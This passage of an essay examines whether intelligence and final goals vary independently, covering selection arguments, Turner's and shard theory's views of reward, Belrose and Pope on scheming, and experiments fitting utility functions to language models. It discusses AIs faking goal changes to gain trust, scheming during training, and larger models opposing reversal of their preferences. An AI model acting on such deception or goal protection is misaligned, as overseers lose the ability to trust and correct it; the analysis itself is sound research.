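A reader replied that ants are very successful without being clever. Small programs that replicated using few resources and adopted useful methods from one another might likewise beat very intelligent agents by being fast, numerous and varied. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be true of ants, but bacteria keep evolving resistance to the antibiotics we have used against them for decades.

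The human evidence also supports only part of the argument. As lumpenspace points out, people invented birth control and founded monasteries, so their goals moved away from having as many descendants as possible. This suggests that the goals of intelligent beings can drift. But neither practice obviously helps anyone win an evolutionary competition, so the examples count somewhat against the idea that selection determines which goals they drift toward.

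### Five costs of wanting only paperclips

According to lumpenspace, a highly capable agent that kept paperclips as its final goal would have to do at least five things:

1. Learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to overcome its rivals.
2. Keep a coherent idea of a paperclip while its picture of the world changes.
3. Go on treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it acquired this goal by accident.
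4. Resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable.
5. Defend its future against competitors that aim directly at general power.

The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer will do research and gather resources as long as they help it make paperclips. This fully answers the point about learning, since an agent that loved intelligence would have to study the same subjects. That agent might even be at a disadvantage, because it would also pursue knowledge that was no use in the competition. Bostrom gives the example of inconsistent beliefs about probability, which a clever bookmaker can exploit. An agent that never bets loses little by keeping such beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

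A paperclip maximizer that does research still has to redefine paperclips when its ontology changes. Lumpenspace expects this translation to slow it down, while its rivals optimize more directly for what really exists. But an agent that wanted more intelligence would face a similar problem, because intelligence isn't a term in the equations of physics either. It would have to decide whether running the same mind twice as fast counted, or running two copies. The paperclip maximizer can also spend a million years gathering matter before it needs to settle the hard cases of what counts as a paperclip.

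It isn't clear that discovering that a goal arose by accident undermines it. An agent that wants to make paperclips has no reason to stop when it learns where that goal came from, unless it also wants its goals to have a respectable history. An agent that valued intelligence would find that training or selection had given it that goal too.

A paperclip maximizer would accept modifications that improve its methods, so refusing to change its final goal would put it at a disadvantage only if changing that goal would make it more competitive. Game theory, the study of how agents respond to one another's choices, offers some cases where that could happen.

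Every competitor has to use resources for defence, so the paperclip maximizer falls behind only if it turns resources into paperclips while its rivals invest theirs in growth. It usually has good reason to wait. A tonne of steel makes about a million paperclips, but if the agent can invest the steel and double its stock every year, after 20 years it will have enough for about a trillion. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible within a week would use the steel now and lose the competition. Selection could therefore eliminate impatient goals quite quickly, but narrow goals, such as maximizing paperclips over the long run, need not be impatient.

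Lumpenspace replies that doing research "for now" doesn't settle the matter, because selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up when it reflects or meets something unexpected. This fairly answers anyone who thinks instrumental convergence proves narrow goals will survive. But the argument needs evidence that narrow goals hold up worse than a love of intelligence does, and the five costs provide little.

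### Systems that only want to spread

Christiano suggested another disadvantage in his comments on Arbital's article. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of them good at multiplying whether or not they served the agent's overall goal. The agent might constantly have to suppress these processes, much as a body suppresses cells that would otherwise become cancers. A system that only wanted to reproduce and expand its influence might have to do less of this, because it could let its internal character change freely under competitive pressure.

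This is harder to answer with the usual reply, because doing research and gathering resources wouldn't keep the agent's own parts working toward paperclips. But Christiano allows that an agent may need to control its internal processes to behave competently at all. A tumour spreads until it kills the body it depends on, and a mind whose parts competed for memory would probably plan badly. A spreading system could therefore save only the extra effort of keeping competent processes directed at one particular goal.

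A machine devoted to human welfare, or to intelligence for its own sake, would have to do the same extra work. Christiano's suggestion therefore counts against Land's favoured goal as well as against making paperclips.

### What a 1% advantage would do

Even a small disadvantage can matter if it compounds. Suppose two types of agent start out equally numerous, and the ratio of the first type's numbers to the second's rises by 1% every round. After 500 rounds, the first type is 1.01^500, or about 145, times as numerous. If the environment can support only 1,000 agents in total, about seven of them belong to the second type. In Christiano's toy race, a 5% handicap hardly changed the odds because luck decided a single contest, but here the disadvantage builds up over many rounds.

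The result depends on both the difference and the competition lasting. If the slower type copies its rival's methods and catches up after 50 rounds, the ratio stays at 1.01^50, or about 1.6, and the slower type keeps 38% of the population. If the agents instead divide up all the resources after 100 rounds and can defend their shares, the slower type keeps 27%. A large lead at the start can also last a long time. If the slower type begins with 1,000 times as many agents, the faster one needs about 694 rounds to match its numbers.

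Paperclip maximizers can also become a minority without disappearing. If both types have room to expand, the number of maximizers can keep rising while their share of the population falls.

These calculations assume the 1% difference in growth that a defender of the selection argument needs to establish. Nobody has measured how much a narrow final goal slows an agent's growth, and a patient paperclip maximizer might not grow more slowly at all. But a lasting difference would count against empirical orthogonality wherever agents kept competing for long enough.

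### When one agent wins early

Competition might not last long enough to remove narrow goals. An agent with a narrow goal could become far more powerful than its rivals and then prevent new ones from arising, so its goal would only have to survive competition until then. Bostrom calls a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition a singleton.

Lumpenspace considers this the strongest objection to the selection argument, but replies that winning wouldn't let an agent stop thinking. It would still need intelligence to repair itself, manage the solar system, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict.

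That is true, but a paperclip maximizer can use intelligence for these tasks without valuing it for its own sake. Once it has no rivals, there are no competing agents for selection to act on. A singleton can also give up some power for the sake of stability, which is too risky for competing agents. Bostrom points out that a singleton might decide not to develop a technology that could threaten its internal stability, while an agent with rivals might have to develop it before they did.

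The best remaining reply is that competition could start again inside the singleton. Suppose it has a million copies of itself spread over many star systems, and a fault makes one of them care only about spreading. If the faulty copy and its descendants grow 1% more than the rest in each round of copying, they will be as numerous as the others after about 1,390 rounds. But the singleton would have all that time to notice them, and at the start it would need to stop only one copy. It is hard to say whether it could do so across distances that light takes years to cross.

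### When an agent has reason to change its own goal

An agent may also change its final goal deliberately, because the change serves the goal it already has. Bostrom lists four situations in which this could make sense:

- *Social signalling.* Other agents may be able to see what an agent wants and decide how to treat it accordingly. An agent that others don't trust could make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let them verify the change.
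- *Social preferences.* Others may care about an agent's goals for their own sake. A rival might offer a paperclip maximizer a steelworks if it came to care about forests.
- *Preferences about its own goals.* An agent may want to be the kind of agent that has certain values, such as compassion. Some people who decide to have a child similarly want to become someone who loves that child for its own sake.
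- *Storage costs.* A part of the utility function may take more resources to store than it is worth. If a rule about gold paperclips costs the agent ten paperclips to keep, and has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining it 1,000, the agent should delete the rule.

Only some of these situations threaten narrow goals. The need to save storage favours simple goals, such as making paperclips. An agent with preferences about its own goals might change them, but a pure paperclip maximizer has no such preferences. Signalling and social preferences could affect almost any agent, but only while it has to deal with others whose reactions matter to it.

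### A promise to Alice

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines what could happen when an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to deal with others. In one case, a woman called Alice can be nice or mean to the AGI. The AGI would like to promise her a reward for being nice, but once she has been nice, it will have no reason to give her the reward.

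Suppose a paperclip maximizer promises Alice a reward if she lets it use her factory. Using the factory would gain it 1,000 paperclips, and giving the reward would leave it with 300 fewer. Once it has used the factory, it can reward Alice and have 700, or break its promise and have 1,000, so it would break its promise. Alice can foresee this, so she refuses, and the maximizer gains no paperclips.

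The AGI can solve the problem by changing its utility function so that a broken promise counts as a loss of 500 paperclips. Keeping its promise then scores 700, compared with 500 for breaking it. If Alice can see that the change is real, she lets the AGI use the factory. The AGI ends up with 700 paperclips instead of none, so the change was worthwhile even by its original utility function.

A good reputation can sometimes also lead others to trust an agent. But Miller and colleagues note that reputation may matter less to an agent that can rewrite itself, because it could cheat first and make itself trustworthy afterwards. It would benefit even more if it could fake the change, or hide a program that later restored its old goal. Other agents would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake.

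A machine devoted to human welfare would have the same trouble with Alice if it could save more lives by keeping her reward, so this case doesn't show that narrow goals are a special handicap. The paperclip maximizer also still aims to make paperclips and has only added a second concern.

A series of such changes could take an agent much further from its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer ally and each adopt a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 of each, while joining the third AGI would lead to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared goal, war scores 100 and joining scores 150, so they join. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to destroy paperclips,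 although it agreed to every change.

The agent could have protected itself by committing from the start to refuse any later change that reduced the expected number of paperclips. But its allies would then have had less reason to trust that it had come to value thumbtacks.

### How far such changes would go

How much of its original goal an AGI keeps depends on the competition. Miller and colleagues think an AGI far stronger than everyone else would not need to change its goal. An AGI that had to deal with a few powerful agents would probably make some changes. The changes would be most extreme if many AGIs with the same technology competed for scarce resources, a slight disadvantage was fatal, and they didn't cooperate to limit the competition. Each would then have to devote almost its whole utility function to influencing the others. A former paperclip maximizer might still give paperclips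 a small weight, especially if it had protected its goal in the way just described.

Even then, the survivors might not all have the same goal. If aggressive agents win disputes with passive ones but ruin themselves fighting one another, the population may settle into a mixture of the two.

Miller and his co-authors present these cases as counterexamples to strong orthogonality, but they use the term differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any combination of goal and level of intelligence, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The cases count only against the strong thesis. In the terms used so far, they challenge empirical orthogonality, and only in environments where other agents are powerful enough to matter.

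They also disagree with Land about which goals competition would favour. He expects agents to end up valuing intelligence, Christiano considers agents that only want to spread, and Miller and colleagues describe agents built to influence one another. These goals would often lead to similar behaviour, but they can conflict. For example, an agent might spread faster by making simple copies of itself than by thinking, or gain an ally by giving up some of its power. Hard competition would quite plausibly remove many goals, but these arguments don't establish which goal would replace them.

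### What would count against the selection argument

Lumpenspace lists five observations that would weaken the case: models that keep their literal training targets, self-modifying systems that protect the goals they inherited, narrow agents that routinely beat intelligence-seeking ones, evidence that reflection doesn't tend to unsettle parochial goals in humans or AI systems, and a singleton that locks in a narrow goal before selection can act on it.

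A contest between intelligence-seeking and narrow agents would be the easiest experiment to run. Researchers could have both types compete for computing power in a simulated economy. The agents would have to start as equally good planners and differ only in their final goals, because if the narrow agents were worse planners, their defeat wouldn't be evidence about their goals. The narrow agents would also need to be free to do research as a means to their goals, since a rule that they only make paperclips would decide the result in advance.

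The human evidence about the effects of reflection is mixed. Some people lose interest in their childhood religion or football team when they think about it, while others become more devoted to it over a lifetime of careful thought.

A singleton that locked in a narrow goal would not refute the claim about what selection favours. But lumpenspace admits that it would make the argument much less comforting, even if the argument proved right in the long run.

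## The argument that trained neural networks have no definite final goal

People who ask whether an AI's final goal would survive reflection or competition assume that it has one. Some researchers doubt that neural networks, the technology behind today's most capable AI systems, have a final goal. If they are right, a language model could become extremely capable without trying to achieve any one thing, and it would be unclear where to put it on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals.

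### What training changes

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Programmers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a language model, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next in a text. If it gave that word a probability of 10%, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If an adjustment raises the probability to 20%, the loss falls to about 1.6.

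In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the weights to increase a reward. Suppose a robot can either pick up a piece of litter or stand still, and a single weight, w, sets the probability of picking it up at 1/(1 + e^−w). When w is 0, the robot picks up litter half the time. A simple training method multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with w, then adds the result to w. If the robot picks up the litter and earns a reward of 1, that rate is 0.5, so w rises to 0.5 and the probability of picking up litter next time rises to about 62%. The update changes w, but it leaves the robot with no record of the reward and no statement that reward is worth having.

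A large network might come to represent its loss or reward, but nothing in training requires it to. We therefore need to distinguish three things people call an AI's goal. The *training objective* is the loss or reward that the training program uses. An *internal goal* is something the network represents internally and uses to compare possible actions. An *attributed goal* is one that observers ascribe to a system because it explains the system's behavior.

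For example, suppose trainers press a reward button whenever a robot drops litter into a bin. The training objective is to get button presses. The network might contain a representation of a clean floor that the robot uses to choose plans, or it might contain only habits, such as moving towards crumpled paper. In either case, observers would probably say that the robot wants to tidy up. If it then emptied the bin onto the floor and started again, they would have to attribute some other goal to it, even though its weights hadn't changed.

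### Three ways to lack a definite final goal

A definite final goal is a single goal that is stable across contexts, ranks outcomes consistently and guides most of a system's behaviour. People who deny that neural networks have such a goal may mean that networks have no goals, many goals that depend on the context, or one goal with vague boundaries.

If trained neural networks have no final goal, the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't make it false. Weak orthogonality could still hold, since the design it requires needn't be a neural network. Empirical orthogonality would fail for networks because a system with no final goal can't have an arbitrary one, not because intelligence pushes goals in a particular direction.

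If a trained network has many goals that depend on the context, it might pursue paperclips in a factory and good manners in conversation. Training would then be unlikely to produce a paperclip maximizer, which pursues paperclips everywhere, unless the network's goals later settled into a single one. The many goals could still be strange, so this claim challenges the usual picture of a single-minded machine more than it challenges the idea that AI systems could have arbitrary aims.

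A single goal with vague boundaries is the least serious problem for the thesis. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). If nearly every small black dot around a frog is a fly, the frog catches as many flies by aiming at dots as by aiming at flies, so its success doesn't show which it is aiming at. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise answer. But the frog still catches flies, and a machine could still use up a lot of steel making paperclips even if its goal left it unclear whether plastic clips count.

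### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022, Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, challenged the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He defined such an agent as one that would reliably choose reward over completing its task if it could have only one. For example, a litter-collecting robot that wanted reward would press its own reward button and leave the litter on the floor.

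Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When the robot drops litter into the bin, those computations are mostly about litter. If the robot later discovers that the button produces reward, it has no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about getting reward. Pressing the button would also train the robot to press it more and tidy less. A robot that cared about tidying and could foresee this would leave the button alone, much as Gandhi refuses the pill.

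One objection is that training selects the agents that get the most reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as litter ending up in the bin. Evolution likewise selected animals for passing on their genes without making them want to do so.

Theorems also prove that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real agents, because they rely on much more exploration than a real agent could survive. A real robot that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself. If human brains met the theorems' conditions, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug if it was rewarding enough.

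The argument works best for systems that learn directly how to act. A reader of Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that AIXI maximizes reward by design, and that programs like AlphaGo combine learned rules of thumb with a search that maximizes reward directly. Turner agrees about AIXI but doubts that real training produces anything like it. He suspects the important factor is how much of a system's computation is search while it runs.

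Turner has since revised another part of the argument. He originally thought an agent early in its training was no more likely to think about getting reward than about making the walls blue. In 2025 he wrote that he hadn't understood how pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, would change this. A pretrained model may already know about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, so it could start by reasoning about what will score well, and training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers this an empirical question. That is a large concession, because developers normally pretrain language models before using reinforcement learning on them.

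Even in its original form, the argument implies that a network's internal goal can differ from its training objective, not that the network has no goal. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes a later essay in which Turner criticizes a common plan for making AI safe: express what people want as a loss function, train an AI with it, and get the AI to care only about that function. Turner thinks each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If he is right, designers can't give an AI a goal simply by writing it down as an objective. But the litter robot's goal would still depend on what the trainers rewarded, so it wouldn't be arbitrary.

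### Shard theory

Pope and Turner developed this idea into shard theory, which they proposed as an account of human values. A shard is an influence on decisions, formed by past rewards and active only in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. After enough such experiences, the person has a "friendship shard".

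When several shards are active at once, they combine in a way that Pope and Turner compare to bidding. Suppose a child at a party sees juice in the kitchen. One shard bids 3 for going to get it and another bids 2 for staying with friends, so the child goes to the kitchen. If a best friend arrives and the second bid rises to 5, the child stays. This resembles an ordinary weighing of goals, except that a shard makes no bid when nothing activates it. If the child can't see any juice and isn't thirsty, juice may have no influence on what the child does.

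On this account, a person has many goals, none of which controls the others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a similar example, in which people eat without restraint when they are hungry but remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. Heylighen thinks such inconsistency is useful because it helps people adapt to very different circumstances.

The same example suggests how one goal could come to dominate. Someone who wants to lose weight can shop after lunch and buy no biscuits, so there are none at home when hunger returns. The wish to lose weight prevails because it can influence plans for the whole day, whereas the urge to eat affects only what the person does when hungry.

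Shard theory itself may predict this. The online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduces a list of the theory's nine main claims, one of which is that "agentic shards will seize power". A participant had long thought that such a takeover would be a problem for the theory, and was confused to find it on the list. He wondered whether shard theory was only meant to describe an intermediate stage.

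Another participant thinks the theory describes current language models fairly well, because they aren't maximizers and don't treat reward as their target. But he expects both to change by default as systems become more intelligent and reflect more. A competition among shards could end with a system that in effect maximizes one goal or a fixed collection of them. Critics also complain that shard theorists neglect how a rational agent would emerge from a collection of shards, and one advocate agreed that this is a substantial gap in the theory.

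Until someone fills that gap, shard theory gives a reason to doubt that present networks have definite final goals, but not a reason to expect that more capable ones will lack them. The list also includes the claim that trainers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing what they reward. If that claim is true, someone who wanted a machine that cared about paperclips could presumably train one.

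### Belrose and Pope against inner goals

Belrose and Pope mainly dispute an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own ends later. Nearly any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that behaved well without scheming would need a fairly specific goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reasons that there are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

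Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Researchers taught a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 ways to answer the remaining problems. Almost all of these get most of the problems wrong, yet networks do learn to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't use a count of the possibilities to predict what training will produce.

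Someone might answer that counting works for goals even though it fails for behaviour. Belrose and Pope think this would make sense only if an AI had something like a goal slot whose contents determined what it did, a view they call goal realism. They draw on Millidge's argument that the flexibility to hold any goal takes a lot of resources, and conclude that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot. They instead favour goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many context-dependent rules of thumb and that talk of goals is just a way of describing some patterns in its behaviour. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was a fallback, since anyone who already rejects the counting argument doesn't need it.

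Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system needn't be the system's goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes surgical plans, another network estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it compares ten plans, it will probably choose a cautious version of an ordinary operation. If it compares an enormous number, it may find one that exploits a flaw in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect the system to propose blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the scoring network learned from ordinary plans and there is no reason to expect it to give blackmail an especially low estimate.

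This argument is convincing for the hospital system, which scores the wording of a plan without predicting the plan's consequences. A system that predicted and scored consequences might predict that blackmail would prevent lawsuits. So the example shows that an internal score isn't necessarily a goal, but it doesn't show that such a score can never be one.

Reducing goals to behaviour also leaves open how a network would act outside its training. Belrose and Pope accept that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. On their view, asking what a network's goal is therefore means asking what it would do in situations that training didn't cover. They acknowledge that nobody knows which of its learned patterns would dominate there. If a network would act like a paperclip maximizer in every situation, it would be equally dangerous with or without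 a goal slot.

Readers returned to the essay after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, and one argued that counting, done properly, does predict that networks will learn to add. Suppose 20 bits determine a network's behaviour. A rule that takes 5 bits to state leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings produce it. A rule that takes 10 bits leaves 10 free, so only 1,024 settings produce it. More settings therefore produce a simple rule than a complex one, and addition is much simpler than a table of random answers.

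This is a good reply to the parody, but it means that the number of possible goals no longer matters much by itself. The argument now depends on whether the goal that developers intend is simpler for a network than the alternatives. The readers disagreed about that, and Belrose and Pope had already objected that "simple" is ambiguous.

### Language models as producers of characters

A language model learns from text by millions of people who wanted different things. It can write a miser's diary and then a saint's with the same weights. Some researchers therefore describe language models as simulators, which produce characters without being any of them.

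In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, Marks (2024) says that a simulator is not a single persistent agent. Training makes it better at predicting the next word, but neither the simulator nor its characters need to have good prediction as a goal. Some characters may have no goals at all.

Marks still applies the orthogonality thesis to the characters. He thinks a goal-seeking character's complexity can probably vary independently of what it wants. An advanced simulator could produce a character that maximizes a utility function and tries to affect the real world, either because a user asked for one or by accident. An accident might happen if a prompt described events so improbable that the most likely explanation was that a superintelligence was involved, and the simulator then had to portray that superintelligence.

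However, the characters a network portrays might not combine intelligence and goals so freely. Most of the brilliant people in its training text have recognizably human motives, and it may have learned to portray people obsessed with paperclips as comic figures who plan badly. A user could try to correct this with a detailed description of the character, but experiments would be needed to show whether that produces an equally good planner.

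The view that a network has no persistent character also fits today's products less well than models trained only to predict text, because developers now train their models to play much the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation. That character could have more definite goals than the network that produces it.

### Heylighen on values learned from text

Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models because they learn human values and human knowledge from the same text. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" is very likely to continue with "wrong" or "evil", because it has learned from people who nearly all think such killing is wrong. One set of probabilities reflects both what people believe and what they approve of, and the model doesn't first list the possible endings and then judge them by a separate moral standard.

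Heylighen argues that a model would design a paperclip factory in the same way. If a user asked for a system that maximized production, the model might suggest new materials and better machines. He puts the probability that it would suggest using human bodies at zero, because almost nothing the model has read makes that a plausible next step. The values it learned would affect every stage of the plan, even if the user never mentioned them.

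This describes an ordinary request well, but what is plausible depends on the context. People have also written thrillers, confessions and fraudsters' emails, and a model has to represent cruel and dishonest values to predict such text. A model can represent a value without being guided by it, just as a con artist can understand what honest people expect of one another. Marks makes the related claim that any simulator able to threaten human survival would understand human preferences.

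Heylighen's own advice to developers supports this objection. He says that models need guardrails because users may ask for bomb-making instructions or a blackmail note, and that a model trying to save a user's job might blackmail the user's boss. If a model's knowledge and values were inseparable, it wouldn't need additional training to stop it from using what it knows about blackmail.

Even very unlikely outputs can occur often if a model gives enough answers. If a model proposed something terrible in one answer out of a million, and gave a billion answers a day, it would do so about 1,000 times a day.

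Heylighen can reply that this additional training gives models more human values, and it does in the models companies sell today. But developers choose what the training rewards, and someone with other aims could reward something else. Bostrom allows that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit its motives, though he warns that later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model is less closely connected to human motives, because it learns from what people write. Heylighen has a good reason to expect human-like answers by default, and this counts somewhat against empirical orthogonality for models trained mainly on human text. But he hasn't shown that human values would survive a lot of training for something else.

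### How definite goals could arise

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, describes how a network could have an internal goal in a strong sense. Training might produce a network that itself searches through possible plans or actions and picks the ones that score best by an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. The network's objective could differ from the training objective, because training checks only its outputs. A litter robot that searched for plans to clear the floor would do well in training, but so might one that searched for plans to fill the bin.

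Belrose and Pope's hospital planner shows that a system can search in this way without single-mindedly pursuing a goal. But a network that has to solve many unfamiliar problems can't rely entirely on stored answers, and searching for a plan is one way to solve them. The definition of a learned optimizer doesn't settle whether the same objective would guide those searches in every context.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that mixed goals might become more definite as minds become more intelligent. More intelligent minds, he argues, find more compressed ways to represent things, as physicists do when they replace many separate rules with one law. If the same is true of goals, a network with hundreds of loosely related goals would tend to develop fewer, simpler ones. Ngo thinks the simplest goals resemble filling the universe with copies of some small pattern, as a paperclip maximizer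 would.

One reader objected that a mind can find a shorter description of its goals without changing them. Someone with 365 reminders to feed the dog, one for each day of the year, could replace them with "feed the dog every day" and still feed it just as often. Ngo's conclusion requires some goals to disappear, which is more like giving up the dog to simplify life. Ngo replies that goals and beliefs aren't cleanly separate, and that his own mind often tries to simplify his moral goals much as it tries to simplify his beliefs.

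Another reader pointed out that a dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled animal's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. A great mathematician may have a compact understanding of calculus but also wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. So intelligence may compress old goals while making new ones possible, and the total complexity of an agent's goals could grow. These examples make Ngo's conclusion doubtful, although none involves a mind that can rewrite itself.

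Ngo says his argument is consistent with the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which agents are possible. It does count against empirical orthogonality, because he predicts that intelligence pushes goals in a particular direction, towards paperclip maximization. If he is right, the failure of empirical orthogonality would not rule out paperclip maximizers, and intelligence would make them more likely.

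The thesis might also apply to systems that have no internal goals, since Bostrom allowed for machines with nothing like human beliefs or desires. An engineer could try to build such a machine around a language model that has no final goal. A simple program would prompt the model for several plans and an estimate of how many paperclips each would produce, carry out the plan with the highest estimate, and repeat. This resembles Armstrong's proposal to connect an oracle to a less intelligent agent. The model might refuse, or its estimates might be bad, but its lack of a final goal wouldn't stop the combined system from making paperclips.

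## What experiments on language models show about their goals

A language model with a definite final goal should rank outcomes consistently and pursue the same end when its circumstances change. Researchers have tested models for both, and have retrained models to find out whether values can change while abilities stay the same. These experiments provide evidence about the agents that current methods produce, but they cannot refute weak orthogonality, which only requires that some suitable agent could exist.

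### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Taylor argued that agents should have more consistent preferences as they become more intelligent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found this pattern in 23 language models.

The researchers used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each model had to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

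They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. If both variances are 1 and x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. If x is 3 higher, the figure is about 98%.

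These functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The researchers also looked for circular preferences, which make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

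Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes fairly consistently when asked, but weaker evidence that the ranking guides what they do. The models only had to name a painting, not rescue one, and even the largest often named something other than their apparent favourite.

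### Adding a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how models trade one good against another. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

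Khan and colleagues didn't repeat the original analysis exactly, because they averaged the model's ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. Still, a model that strongly preferred Japanese lives should easily have been able to give a less neutral answer.

A large exchange rate doesn't require a strong preference, however. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of N lives in a country as a ln N + b. If a is 0.1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 0.23 higher for Japan, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. But in a choice between one life in each country, with both variances equal to 1, the model picks the Japanese life only about 56% of the time. The exchange rate is large here mainly because the number of lives barely affects the utility, which may mean the model isn't weighing lives at all.

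Mazeika and colleagues noticed that a model sometimes kept answering "A" whichever outcome was listed there, and they interpreted this as indifference. They averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the utility functions fit better. But averaging removes only a bias towards one position in the list. If a model favours a country because of some superficial association with its name, it will do so in both orders. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, suggest that such weak cues may determine a model's answer when it has no real preference.

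Khan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and four other models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. In another experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating greatly affected their preferences about long-term orientation but had almost no effect on their preferences about hierarchy.

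By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. Both findings could be right, because a comparison across all 500 outcomes can look stable even if the model's smaller preferences depend on the wording. For example, one outcome was an asteroid devastating the Earth, which a model is likely to rank below getting a kayak whatever language the question is in.

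Research from 2026 has raised further doubts. A model that picks A over B should also pick an improved version of A over B, but Graham and colleagues cite a study by Ajayi and co-authors in which models at every level of capability often didn't. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who found that the preferences models state don't predict how they behave on real tasks. So the utility functions may summarize broad patterns in what models say without being the goals that direct their work.

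### Why larger models agree with one another

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. This would be evidence against empirical orthogonality, the kind that suggests intelligence pushes different minds towards the same ends, only if the models had started from many different places. But they learned from much of the same text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap causes the similarity. Developers also train their models to do similar jobs, which may make their utilities more alike. Separating these explanations from an effect of intelligence would require training equally capable models on very different data.

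The content of the shared preferences gives little support to Land's idea that intelligent agents come to value power and intelligence for their own sake. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, but this preference didn't grow with capability. More capable models generally disliked coercive power more. Land could fairly reply that these models have never had to compete for survival in the way he describes.

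The researchers also asked each model to compare various outcomes with futures in which one of its own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to be more opposed to losing their strong preferences, much like Gandhi in the story of the pill. For example, such a model might not mind coming to prefer a horse over a kayak, but would object to a future in which it preferred a kayak over a reduction in global poverty.

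An agent that wanted to protect its goals would answer this way, but so might a model that had learned from human writing that people dislike the thought of losing their values. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### How well agents stick to a task

An agent may do badly at a task because it lacks the necessary skills or because it doesn't fully use them. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues try to separate these two causes by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal.

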